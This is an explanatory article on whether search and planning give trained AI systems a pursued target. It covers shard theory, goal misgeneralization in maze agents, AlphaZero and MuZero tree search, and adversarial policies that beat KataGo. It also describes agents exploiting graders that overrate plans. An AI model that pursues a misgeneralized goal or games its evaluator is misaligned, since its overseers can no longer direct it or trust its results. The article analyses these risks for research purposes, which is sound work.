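# Whether explicit search and planning make trained AI systems pursue a target

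## Aiming at a target, shards, and what would count as having a target

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the thinking about it treats alignment as aiming, where people choose a target and then get the system to pursue it. The researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner challenged this view in 2022 with shard theory. They argued that training instead gives a system many learned influences on its behaviour, each active only in some situations, and that no single one of them is the target.

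Turner worked out the objection mainly for networks that turn an observation directly into an action. Many AI systems now contain more than that. Game-playing programs combine a network with a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. Some language models write out a plan before they act, and others run inside a program that gives them a written goal. Each of these designs has a component that looks like a place to put a target, and the question is whether putting a target there makes the system pursue it.

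What alignment work should consist of depends on whether a system pursues one target. If it does, a small error in the target matters a great deal, because the system uses all its competence to pursue the wrong thing, but correcting the target also corrects the system. If the system instead has a mixture of context-dependent tendencies, no single correction exists, and a developer has to find out which tendencies training strengthened and in which situations each one shapes its behavior.

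### Policies, values and search

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns from numerical feedback on its actions. At each step, the agent observes a state and takes an action, which produces a number called the reward. The training process uses the reward to update the policy, the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does.

Reward often comes late; a chess program may get none until the game is over. Researchers therefore work with the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which sums all rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. Exact values are infeasible to compute in any large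 problem, so designers train a network to estimate them. This learned value function can be wrong about a position even when the reward at the end of the game is unambiguous.

Explicit search is a programmed procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and selects among them. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this pairing of a search function with an evaluation function back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and also finds it in Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The search function looks ahead, as human players do in their heads, and the evaluation function gives each position a number. An evaluator can be handwritten, but it can also be the rules of a game, a learned value function, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output) or a set of software tests.

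To look ahead, a program needs a model of its environment. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to how the environment behaves, meaning that the program can compute the result of one action, return to the earlier state, and try another. A model-free agent can't go back after it acts, and it stores what it learns as a policy or value function that covers every state. Pure planning instead computes a solution for the current state and discards it afterwards. Model-based reinforcement learning combines a model with a stored, learned solution. Moerland and colleagues give AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, as an example in which the model is supplied in advance, as the rules of the game.

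Other sources define model-based learning slightly differently. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as estimating a model from data and then planning with it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a learned model may be used only to speed up the training of a model-free method. We therefore can't tell from the label "model-based" whether the trained system searches when it acts.

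### The aiming frame

The aiming frame is the view that alignment consists of choosing a target and getting an AI system to pursue it. It usually divides the problem into two parts, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave them the names now in common use. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that training objective and the objective the trained system uses, if it uses one.

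Specifying a target and getting a system to adopt it can each fail independently. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will get them there, so a system can end up being rewarded for the means. To illustrate a failure of adoption, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either, and both behaviors are consistent with its training record.

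Some of the frame's best-known defenders deny that it implies trained systems have a neat internal slot for the goal. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that the first artificial minds will be a mess of interacting kludges with no clearly separate goal, and that building one with anything like a stable goal slot is most of the difficulty. Shard theorists would agree with much of that prediction, but they disagree with MIRI about whether anyone needs the slot.

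### Shards, and what reward does

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and was strengthened by past reinforcement. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it ("hang out with the friend", "tell a joke"), so the person becomes slightly more likely to have those thoughts in similar company. Udell and Noosphere89's Alignment Forum wiki entry on the theory applies the same definition to artificial networks, where a circuit that receives reinforcement becomes more likely to fire again on similar inputs.

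Nothing in that process writes down a goal. This is the core of Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and the mechanics bear it out for the algorithms he had in view, known as policy-gradient methods. The agent acts for a while. The training program adds up the reward that followed each action, then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that well-rewarded actions become more probable in similar states. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, the adjustment for one action is

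Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a step size, G is the return that followed, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. The return scales the step. It appears nowhere in the finished policy π, which takes in an observation and puts out an action, and which would run exactly as before if someone deleted the reward function.

Turner's firmer conclusion is that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of which outcomes are good. He compares reward to a chisel, which shapes the agent but need not resemble the result. He also predicts that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward itself above all else. His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without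 reward. Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that went along with reward in training. If the goal was the only red object around, then selection for reward was also selection for reaching red things.

The essay is not entirely clear about how far its argument applies. In September 2023 Turner added a note that it addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting, with REINFORCE and the more recent PPO as examples. In the body of the essay, however, he says that he has also considered a few model-based setups and thinks the main lessons carry over, though he allows that the choice of algorithm might affect whether reward becomes the agent's target. He also names two exceptions. Value iteration, a textbook algorithm, keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes them back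 to neighbouring states until they settle. Given enough passes, the resulting policy must pursue a large reward, however distant. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an agent, maximises reward by definition. Turner thinks neither matters in practice, since no real agent tries everything and nothing people train approaches AIXI. But both choose actions by a rule that contains the reward function, a feature that a policy-gradient network lacks and a search procedure may restore.

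In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner uses this point to argue against the aiming frame. An agent that cares about a grader's output, such as a forecast of how many diamonds a plan will produce, has reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, and it need not care about diamonds themselves. He would rather train the desired decision-making influences directly into the agent than rely on a grader that has to resist being exploited.

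Pope went further in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, doubting that any process exists for aligning a system to an arbitrary goal. His example was GPT-4, which was trained to minimise errors in predicting text but, he said, does not pursue that as a goal. He held this view "not very strongly, but somewhat".

### Two agents in a grid

A small example shows how these claims differ. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell, (1,1), of an open grid with five columns and five rows, and moves one cell at a time. Throughout training, the marked cell is the top-right corner, (5,5), and reaching it earns a reward of 1.

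One agent, the corner-walker, is a model-free policy. Training strengthened whatever moves came before a reward, so it learned to go right until it reaches the wall and then go up. The other agent, the path-searcher, runs a written procedure. It reads the position of the mark and stores it as its target. Then it lists the cells one step away, the cells two steps away, and so on until it finds the target, and it follows the route back. Its evaluator only checks whether a cell is the target. Because the procedure lists nearer cells first, the first route it finds is a shortest one. In the training grid, both agents reach the corner in eight steps and get the same score.

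If we move the mark to (2,4), the path-searcher finds a four-step route to it and follows it. The corner-walker goes along the bottom row, climbs the right-hand wall and stops in an empty corner without touching the mark. If we move the mark to (5,3) instead, the corner-walker crosses it on its sixth step, having taken a shortest route. An observer who ends the run at the mark will record a perfect performance, even though the corner-walker takes no account of the mark.

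Suppose a programmer builds a path-searcher that doesn't read the mark but has the coordinates (5,5) stored as its target. When the mark moves, this agent still goes to the old corner, just as the corner-walker does. But it does have a target, although the wrong one, and changing the two stored numbers sends it to (2,4). So moving the mark can't distinguish an agent without a target from an agent with the wrong one. Telling them apart requires inspecting the agent's internals or intervening on them.

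Hubinger proposed a navigation task of this kind in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a version in which a neural network agent was trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

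### Four tests of having a target

The grid suggests four tests. They are this reference's own working criteria because the field has no agreed standard, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

1. The location test: an investigator can find the part of the system that holds the objective. In the path-searcher it is the stored target. In the corner-walker there is only "right, then up", and the corner is where those habits lead.
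2. The replacement test: replacing the objective redirects behaviour. A system is retargetable if it pursues the new objective competently after a change to one compact part, without retraining.
3. The search test: more search brings behaviour closer to the objective.
4. The context test: irrelevant context does not displace the objective.

The search test needs a harder grid, one with walls, where the path-searcher looks only a few steps ahead and scores the furthest cells it can see by their distance from the mark. With a short look-ahead, it walks into a dead end in the direction of the mark and stays there. With a longer one, it finds the way round. The corner-walker has no look-ahead to vary. Changing the context by repainting the walls or adding a useless key doesn't change the path-searcher's route, because its evaluator doesn't use wall colour or keys.

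Two more agents show that the tests can give different results for the same agent. The mark-follower has no search procedure. Training with the mark in every possible place has given it a table of 625 entries, with a good move for each combination of its own position and the mark's. The key-chaser is a path-searcher with one added learned rule, which overwrites the target with the key's position whenever a key is in view.

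| Agent | Location | Replacement | More search | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-walker | No | No | No search to extend | Still goes to the corner |
| Path-searcher | Yes | Yes | Helps | Still goes to the mark |
| Mark-follower | Yes, in its input | Yes | No search to extend | Still goes to the mark |
| Key-chaser | Yes | Until a key appears | Helps, towards the current target | Goes to the key |

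The corner-walker passes the context test and fails the others. The key-chaser has an easily identified target at every moment and searches for it flawlessly, but no one could rely on it to reach the mark, because it would go after the first key instead.

Trained networks are messier than any of these four. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed a model-free network of 3.5 million parameters, trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. They tested it on about 5,000 new mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverged, and it reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Its choice depended in part on the maze's layout. Using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, they could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared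 with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They interpret this as evidence that the network has several goals, which different contexts activate. The improvement in prediction is real but moderate, and much of the network's choice remains unexplained.

The researchers found eleven channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, that tracked the position of the cheese, so the network partly passes the location test. It also partly passes the replacement test. Changing a single activation often sent it towards a spot the researchers chose, but some spots were hard to steer it to, and it sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. In mid-sized mazes, editing one channel averaged 0.647 on a measure of how probable the direct route to the chosen square was, and editing all eleven averaged 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must contain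 cheese-seeking circuitry that the team had not found. The result fits shard theory, and Turner co-wrote the paper, but it comes from small networks in one kind of maze.

A language model showed a different pattern. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text grids towards a goal square specified in the prompt. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, transposing it or swapping start and goal made no statistically significant difference to its performance. However, when a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so the key changed the model's route far more often than it replaced the goal as its target. Some failures in such experiments are not evidence about goals. The model's accuracy dropped as grids grew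 larger and more cluttered, but an agent that gets lost may be pursuing its target as consistently as one that reaches it.

"Has a search procedure" and "has a target" are thus separate claims, and neither implies the other. The mark-follower has a target by every test that applies to it, yet it never searches. The key-chaser searches constantly, but what it searches for depends on which objects are around it. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options scoring high on an explicit objective. They note that a bottle cap keeps water in without optimizing for anything, because it runs no search. But they say in a footnote that they only assume search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

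Anyone can align the path-searcher to any of the 25 cells, so a process for pointing a system at an arbitrary goal does exist when a programmer has written the search and the evaluator compares two cells. Pope's doubt about such a process concerns systems that learn. When a learned value function scores the candidates, or a learned policy proposes them, training influences what the search finds. A shard might even choose the target that the search receives, as the key-chaser's learned rule does.

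## Tree search with learned evaluations in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero taught itself to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A trained neural network proposes moves and scores the positions they lead to, and a hand-coded search procedure combines the two outputs. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go, and its successor, MuZero, also learns a model of the game. People who agree on how these programs work still disagree about whether they pursue their reward. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing where each number in the search comes from.

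### How the search works

The procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, in which each node is a position and each edge is a move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version in AlphaGo Zero. For every move a from a position s, the program stores a prior P(s, a), the probability the network gave that move before any searching. It also stores a visit count N(s, a) and the average Q(s, a) of all the evaluations found so far beneath that move. The search runs many simulations (1,600 per move during training), each with three phases.

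Selection starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each node, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high prior from the network and that the search has seldom tried. The constant c sets the weight of this bonus. Suppose c is 1 and the network gave move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2. After 99 simulations, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4. If only 4 of those simulations tried B, its bonus is about 0.40 and its total 0.80, against 0.68 for A, so the next simulation tries B. If 9 of them tried B, its total is 0.60 against 0.69, and the search returns to A. The search therefore still tries moves with low priors, but it tries them often only if they turn out well.

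Expansion begins when the walk reaches a leaf, a position that the program has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on this position and returns a probability for every legal move and a single number v, its estimate of how the game will end. The probabilities become the priors of the new edges. Older Go programs evaluated a leaf with a rollout, a fast, rough game played from there to the finish. AlphaGo Zero uses v instead, unless the game is already over at the leaf, in which case the program scores it by the rules.

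In the backup phase, the program follows the path back to the root. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and updates Q with the new evaluation, taken from the perspective of the player who made the move. After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited move if it is in a match. Early in training games, it instead samples a move in proportion to the visit counts, for variety.

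### Training the network to imitate the search

AlphaGo Zero started with random network parameters and played 4.9 million games against itself in a run of about three days. The search chose every move for both sides. For each position, the program saved the search probabilities π, which reflect how often the search visited each move, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

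l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

Here p is the network's own move probabilities and λ is a small constant. The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result, the second pulls p towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large.

REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method behind Turner's argument, scales each change to the policy by the return. In AlphaZero's training loss, the result of the game appears only in the value term. The policy term makes a move more probable because the search visited it often, whatever happened later in the game. According to Silver and colleagues, the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone would, so imitating the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

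AlphaGo Zero's value estimate was trained to predict game results, but some of the recorded results rested on its own estimates. To save computing time, it resigned training games once its search value fell below a threshold. DeepMind played a tenth of the games to the end as a check, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won. Results also decided which network generated the training games, because a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one to replace it. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped that contest and updated one network continually.

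Both of those routes operate during training. While choosing a move, the program gets a true result only when its search reaches the end of a game. In the opening of a Go game, 1,600 simulations can't follow many sensible lines to the end, so nearly every evaluation in the tree comes from the network. In a chess position two moves from checkmate, a large share of the evaluations may come from the rules of the game.

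### MuZero plans over predictions only

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the tree. MuZero has three learned functions. One turns its observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The next takes a hidden state and a candidate action and produces another hidden state with a predicted reward. The last produces move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. When a simulation ends after l imagined steps, the backup passes up the estimate

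G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v_l

in which each r is a predicted reward and v_l is the predicted value of the last hidden state. Every term except the discount factor γ is a network output.

When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, it goes no deeper and takes the result from the rules. MuZero's search does not treat finished games differently from other positions, so it can continue past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. MuZero uses the real environment to determine legal moves only at the root of the tree.

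Observed rewards shape MuZero only through training, which makes its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match their targets over five imagined steps. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the observed reward over a number of steps plus the search's value estimate for everything after that, so MuZero learns partly from its own estimates. No part of the loss requires the hidden state to resemble the board. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained an additional network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In a search tree from the board game Gomoku, the pictures blurred for positions that couldn't occur, such as those after the end of the game, but the value estimates stayed consistent.

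Schrittwieser and colleagues note that search of this general type is mathematically guaranteed to converge, as simulations increase without limit, to the optimal policy for a single agent and to the best result each side can force in a two-player game. This guarantee applies to the real game in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it can apply only to the game as the network predicts it.

### The dispute between Gwern Branwen and Alex Turner

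Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, used this guarantee against Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. In a series of online exchanges, he argued that a tree search that runs long enough builds the complete game tree. Every leaf is then a finished game with its true result, so the network's errors no longer affect the outcome of the search. On this view, the network is a cache, which stores earlier results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change which function it computes. Branwen also pointed out that the network's estimates derive from the reward, and he expected the system to correct them eventually.

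Branwen's behavioural evidence is that Go and chess programs with this kind of search became known for giving up territory or pieces when they were ahead, if that made the win safer, and for taking big risks when they were behind. A program with a fixed habit of capturing pieces would not do this. His explanation is that the search tree passes wins and losses up from later positions to earlier ones, without any information about the margin.

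Turner agreed that a system optimises reward if most of the optimisation comes from searching over the reward itself, but he denied that AlphaZero is such a system. AlphaZero learns an evaluator from a reinforcement signal and then improves on that evaluator by search, and he saw no reason why the result must pursue the signal. He thought it could pursue something that went along with the signal in training, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger. He allowed that he and Branwen might be using "optimization target" differently. He also maintained that his essay's lesson extends beyond model-free methods.

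The evidence about margins is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo Zero estimates and optimises the probability of winning, which its value network learns from results of +1 and −1. A search that used only that network, and never reached a finished game, would also give up points for a safer win. The behaviour therefore shows that the evaluation does not depend on margins, but not whether it comes from the rules or the network. Second, older programs ran their rollouts to the end of a game, so the rules scored every simulation, although the simulated games were badly played. How those programs played when ahead is little evidence about a program that replaced rollouts with a learned estimate.

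A third, intermediate position in the same discussion is that a planner pursues its learned value function. When planning, an agent usually relies on this function to evaluate imagined futures, and it can consult the real reward only in rare cases, such as when a game is about to end. With enough training, the learned function might approach the true reward, but this isn't guaranteed in a changing environment where the agent has too many possible actions to try and can't undo some of them. A designer also couldn't easily write a true reward function that scores a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, whereas a learned function can score anything.

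Everyone in the argument accepts that search over true results would optimise them. Branwen describes where the search would end up with unlimited computing, while Turner describes a program that has to move within a few seconds. The factual question is how much the program's choice of move depends on true results at the leaves of its search tree.

### A two-move example

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. Its network values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. The network is wrong, because A loses and B wins. Let p be the share of the evaluated leaves under each move that are finished games, which the rules score correctly, while the network scores the rest at its usual 0.6 or 0.4. The averages are then

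- for A: p · 0 + (1 − p) · 0.6 = 0.6(1 − p)
- for B: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.4 = p + 0.4(1 − p)

B comes out ahead when p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.6(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/6.

| Share of finished games (p) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

The table covers both sides of the dispute. Branwen's argument concerns the bottom row, where the network no longer matters. An opening position in Go is close to the top row, where the program picks whichever move the network prefers. MuZero always stays in the top row because it has no rule-scored leaves. A program that does have them can move down the table during a game, as its search begins to reach the end.

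A larger error by the network raises the threshold, which is the share of leaves that must be finished games before the program changes its choice. If the network wrongly rates A above B by d (here 0.2), the threshold is d/(1 + d). If it gives A 0.95 and B 0.05, d is 0.9 and the threshold is 47%.

The example simplifies the real search in several ways. It gives both moves the same p, but the selection formula sends more visits to the move that looks better, so B might get too few visits for the search to find that it wins. The program also chooses its move by visit count, so the averages affect the choice only indirectly. The example assumes that each finished game shows the true worth of the first move, but some lines in a real tree end with the wrong result because a player blundered later. It also gives the network the same error at every leaf, which could mislead in either direction.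 Search can help without reaching a finished game if the network evaluates later positions more accurately than earlier ones, but more simulations just repeat the network's mistake if it is the same throughout the tree.

### How much search adds to playing strength

AlphaGo Zero provides the clearest measurement of how much search adds to playing strength. Silver and colleagues held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, the full program was rated 5,185, while the same network without search, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, was rated 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

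If the network is a cache of the search, the 2,130-point gap suggests that the cache is missing a great deal. Search accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength, but this may not meet Turner's condition, which was about search over the reward, because AlphaGo Zero searches mostly over the network's estimates.

MuZero's search tree contains no true game results, so it helps show whether the gain from search in Go depends on them. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving as the searches got longer, and it matched AlphaZero, which used the real rules inside its tree. If search in Go were strong because it reached finished games, MuZero should have been weaker. MuZero's network may have learned to predict the result correctly wherever the end of the game was near, which would have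 made up for the missing results. Even so, the gain from search in Go does not seem to depend on having true results during the search.

The gain was much smaller in video games. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Guei and colleagues compared two board games with three Atari games and likewise found that the learned model was better in the board games. Planning corrected the model's errors up to a certain depth, beyond which more simulations could make play worse.

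### What planning contributes to MuZero

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines which of MuZero's uses of search matter. MuZero can use search to produce the targets that its network imitates, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off separately on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full system 100%.

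| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search after training added 7.4 percentage points over no search. Raising the budget to 625 simulations, well above what the agents had trained with, lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the normal budget. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing upright).

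On most of these tasks, then, a trained MuZero is close to a model-free policy that learned from a search. For such a system, what the planner pursues matters less than what the network has learned, which is directly relevant to shard theory (a later section covers this).

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly, regardless of the probabilities the policy network assigns them. Performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator. Sokoban has about five possible actions at each step, so five simulations let the agent evaluate the outcome of each action once and take the one with the highest value. Agents that did this played substantially worse than agents that followed the policy network without any search. The researchers attribute this to the value function being least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes,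 because those actions seldom occurred in training.

This is a problem for the view that the planner pursues its learned value function. The breadth-first planner pursued that function quite directly and did badly. Ordinary MuZero does well because its learned policy keeps the search among familiar actions. The system's behavior depends on both the evaluator and the learned policy, and neither alone would be enough to predict it.

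### Evaluating unfamiliar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the same weakness by testing MuZero's learned model. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For states that the agents visited, they listed every possible sequence of the next four or eight actions and compared the model's predicted reward for each sequence with the actual reward.

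Errors were close to zero over one or two steps and grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They also grew as sequences became less likely under the agent's policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what search can find, because if the model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, looking further ahead in the model won't reveal that the policy is better.

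The researchers tested the consequence by planning with the model alone. They replaced the learned priors with equal ones so that the search could explore freely, and they scored leaves by random play inside the model instead of using the value network. Search with equal priors worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with a perfect model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned priors restored, planning improved on the network's own policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. Because the experiment removed the value network, it doesn't measure how well MuZero plays as designed. When the trained agents planned with all their parts in place, they did substantially better than the policy alone.

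He et al. conclude that the priors save time and also keep the search in regions where the model is accurate. Branwen's convergence argument holds that more search makes the network irrelevant. This is true in the limit for AlphaZero, which searches using the game's real rules. But MuZero's search depends on the network at every depth, and the network predicts the real reward less accurately as the search moves further from familiar behaviour.

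### Training the same search for score

If AlphaZero as a whole already optimised reward, we would not expect a large gain from training it to maximise reward directly. Martin and Sandholm (2025) tried this in *AlphaZeroES*. They kept the search procedure and network architecture of Gumbel MuZero, an AlphaZero variant, and changed only the training objective. The usual objective trains the value estimate to match the episode's score and the policy to match the search. Martin and Sandholm instead maximised the episode score directly. Ordinary gradient training can't do this because the tree search has no usable derivative, so they used evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the parameters and shift towards those that scored better.

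The five single-agent tasks were visiting targets within a time limit, Sokoban, finding a short tour through a set of cities, and two problems of choosing well-placed points. Each experiment had ten four-hour trials. Both methods went through the same number of episodes, and the researchers tried a wide range of learning rates for each. They report a "dramatic improvement" on every task, but they plot the scores as curves and give no numbers. They think a network can support good play without making consistent predictions, and that good play may be easier to learn than consistent prediction.

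The result suggests that the standard training and the pursuit of score can occur separately, which supports Turner. But it comes from very small systems, with hidden layers of 16 units and only 8 simulations per move. A search that small has little chance to correct errors, so the experiment doesn't test Branwen's claim about the limit. Branwen had also anticipated the combination, arguing that AlphaZero would still be a planner with a fixed reward at the end of the game if its parameters were trained with evolution strategies.

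Martin and Sandholm's objective may also make it harder to find the target inside such a system. The standard loss trains v to estimate the result, even if the estimate is poor, whereas their objective allows v to be any number that steers the search towards good scores. The system optimises reward more effectively, but the quantity its search maximises may no longer be an estimate of the result.

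### Attacks on KataGo

The experiments so far measured performance in ordinary play. An opponent that looks for the network's mistakes is a harder test of whether search removes them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero design and the strongest publicly available Go player at the time. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies in its own tree search.

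The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. When KataGo evaluated just 8 positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. Search probably helped because the bad outcome was only one or two moves away, where even a tiny tree can contain the finished game and its true score, which corresponds to a high p in the two-move example.

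The researchers then gave KataGo a handwritten rule against passing early and repeated the attack. The second adversary, trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and letting it get captured. The team's adversaries lose even to amateurs, but human experts can learn the second adversary's method and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

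Search helped much less this time. Against the defended KataGo, the adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search and 95.7% when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. The adversary still won 72% of games against the original KataGo searching 10 million positions per move. Because the 95.7% and 72% figures come from different versions of KataGo, the drop between them isn't an exact measure of the effect of search. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero, where the attacker's win rate fell from 90% without search to 65% with 800 positions per move.

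KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the weakness remained. A new adversary won 65% of games against a retrained version that searched 4,096 positions per move. After another round of retraining, a different adversary won 56% of games against KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Both adversaries again built ring-shaped groups. The retraining helped somewhat, since the attackers win less often than they did against the original network.

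Branwen's answer to the KataGo results was that networks without search tend to be even easier to attack, and the figures bear him out. More search and more training both moved KataGo in the direction he predicted. But they moved it slowly. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a search of 10 million per move still left KataGo losing most of its games to this opponent. A plausible explanation is that the capture comes many moves after the mistake. If the network misjudges the ring in one position, it probably misjudges it in the next several as well, so the evaluations in the tree share the same error and averaging can't remove it. Attackers had to search for these positions, and KataGo would seldom meet them in normal play. (Search that finds and exploits errors in its own evaluator is a different problem, for a later section.)

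### Applying the four tests

The location test gives a different result for each program. In AlphaZero, the code that scores finished games is easy to locate and contains exactly the intended objective. For most moves, though, the score comes from the network's value output. That output is also easy to locate, but it's hard to tell what it responds to because the parameters that produce it also produce the move probabilities. MuZero's search relies only on the network's predictions for its scores.

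Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero is retargetable in the sense defined earlier. For the replacement test, suppose a programmer reverses the scoring of finished games in AlphaZero, so that losing counts as winning, and changes nothing else. In a position where the network correctly gave one move a 0.9 chance of winning under the old rules and another 0.1, the gap is 0.8. By the formula from the example, the program keeps playing to win under the old rules until 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of its leaves are finished games. It would pursue the old goal for most of the game and the new one near the end. The change would not affect MuZero until someone retrained it. The programmer could also reverse the sign of the value estimate, but the learned priors would still favor moves that win under the old rules, and reversing the sign could not make the program aim at something else, such as capturing as many stones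 as possible.

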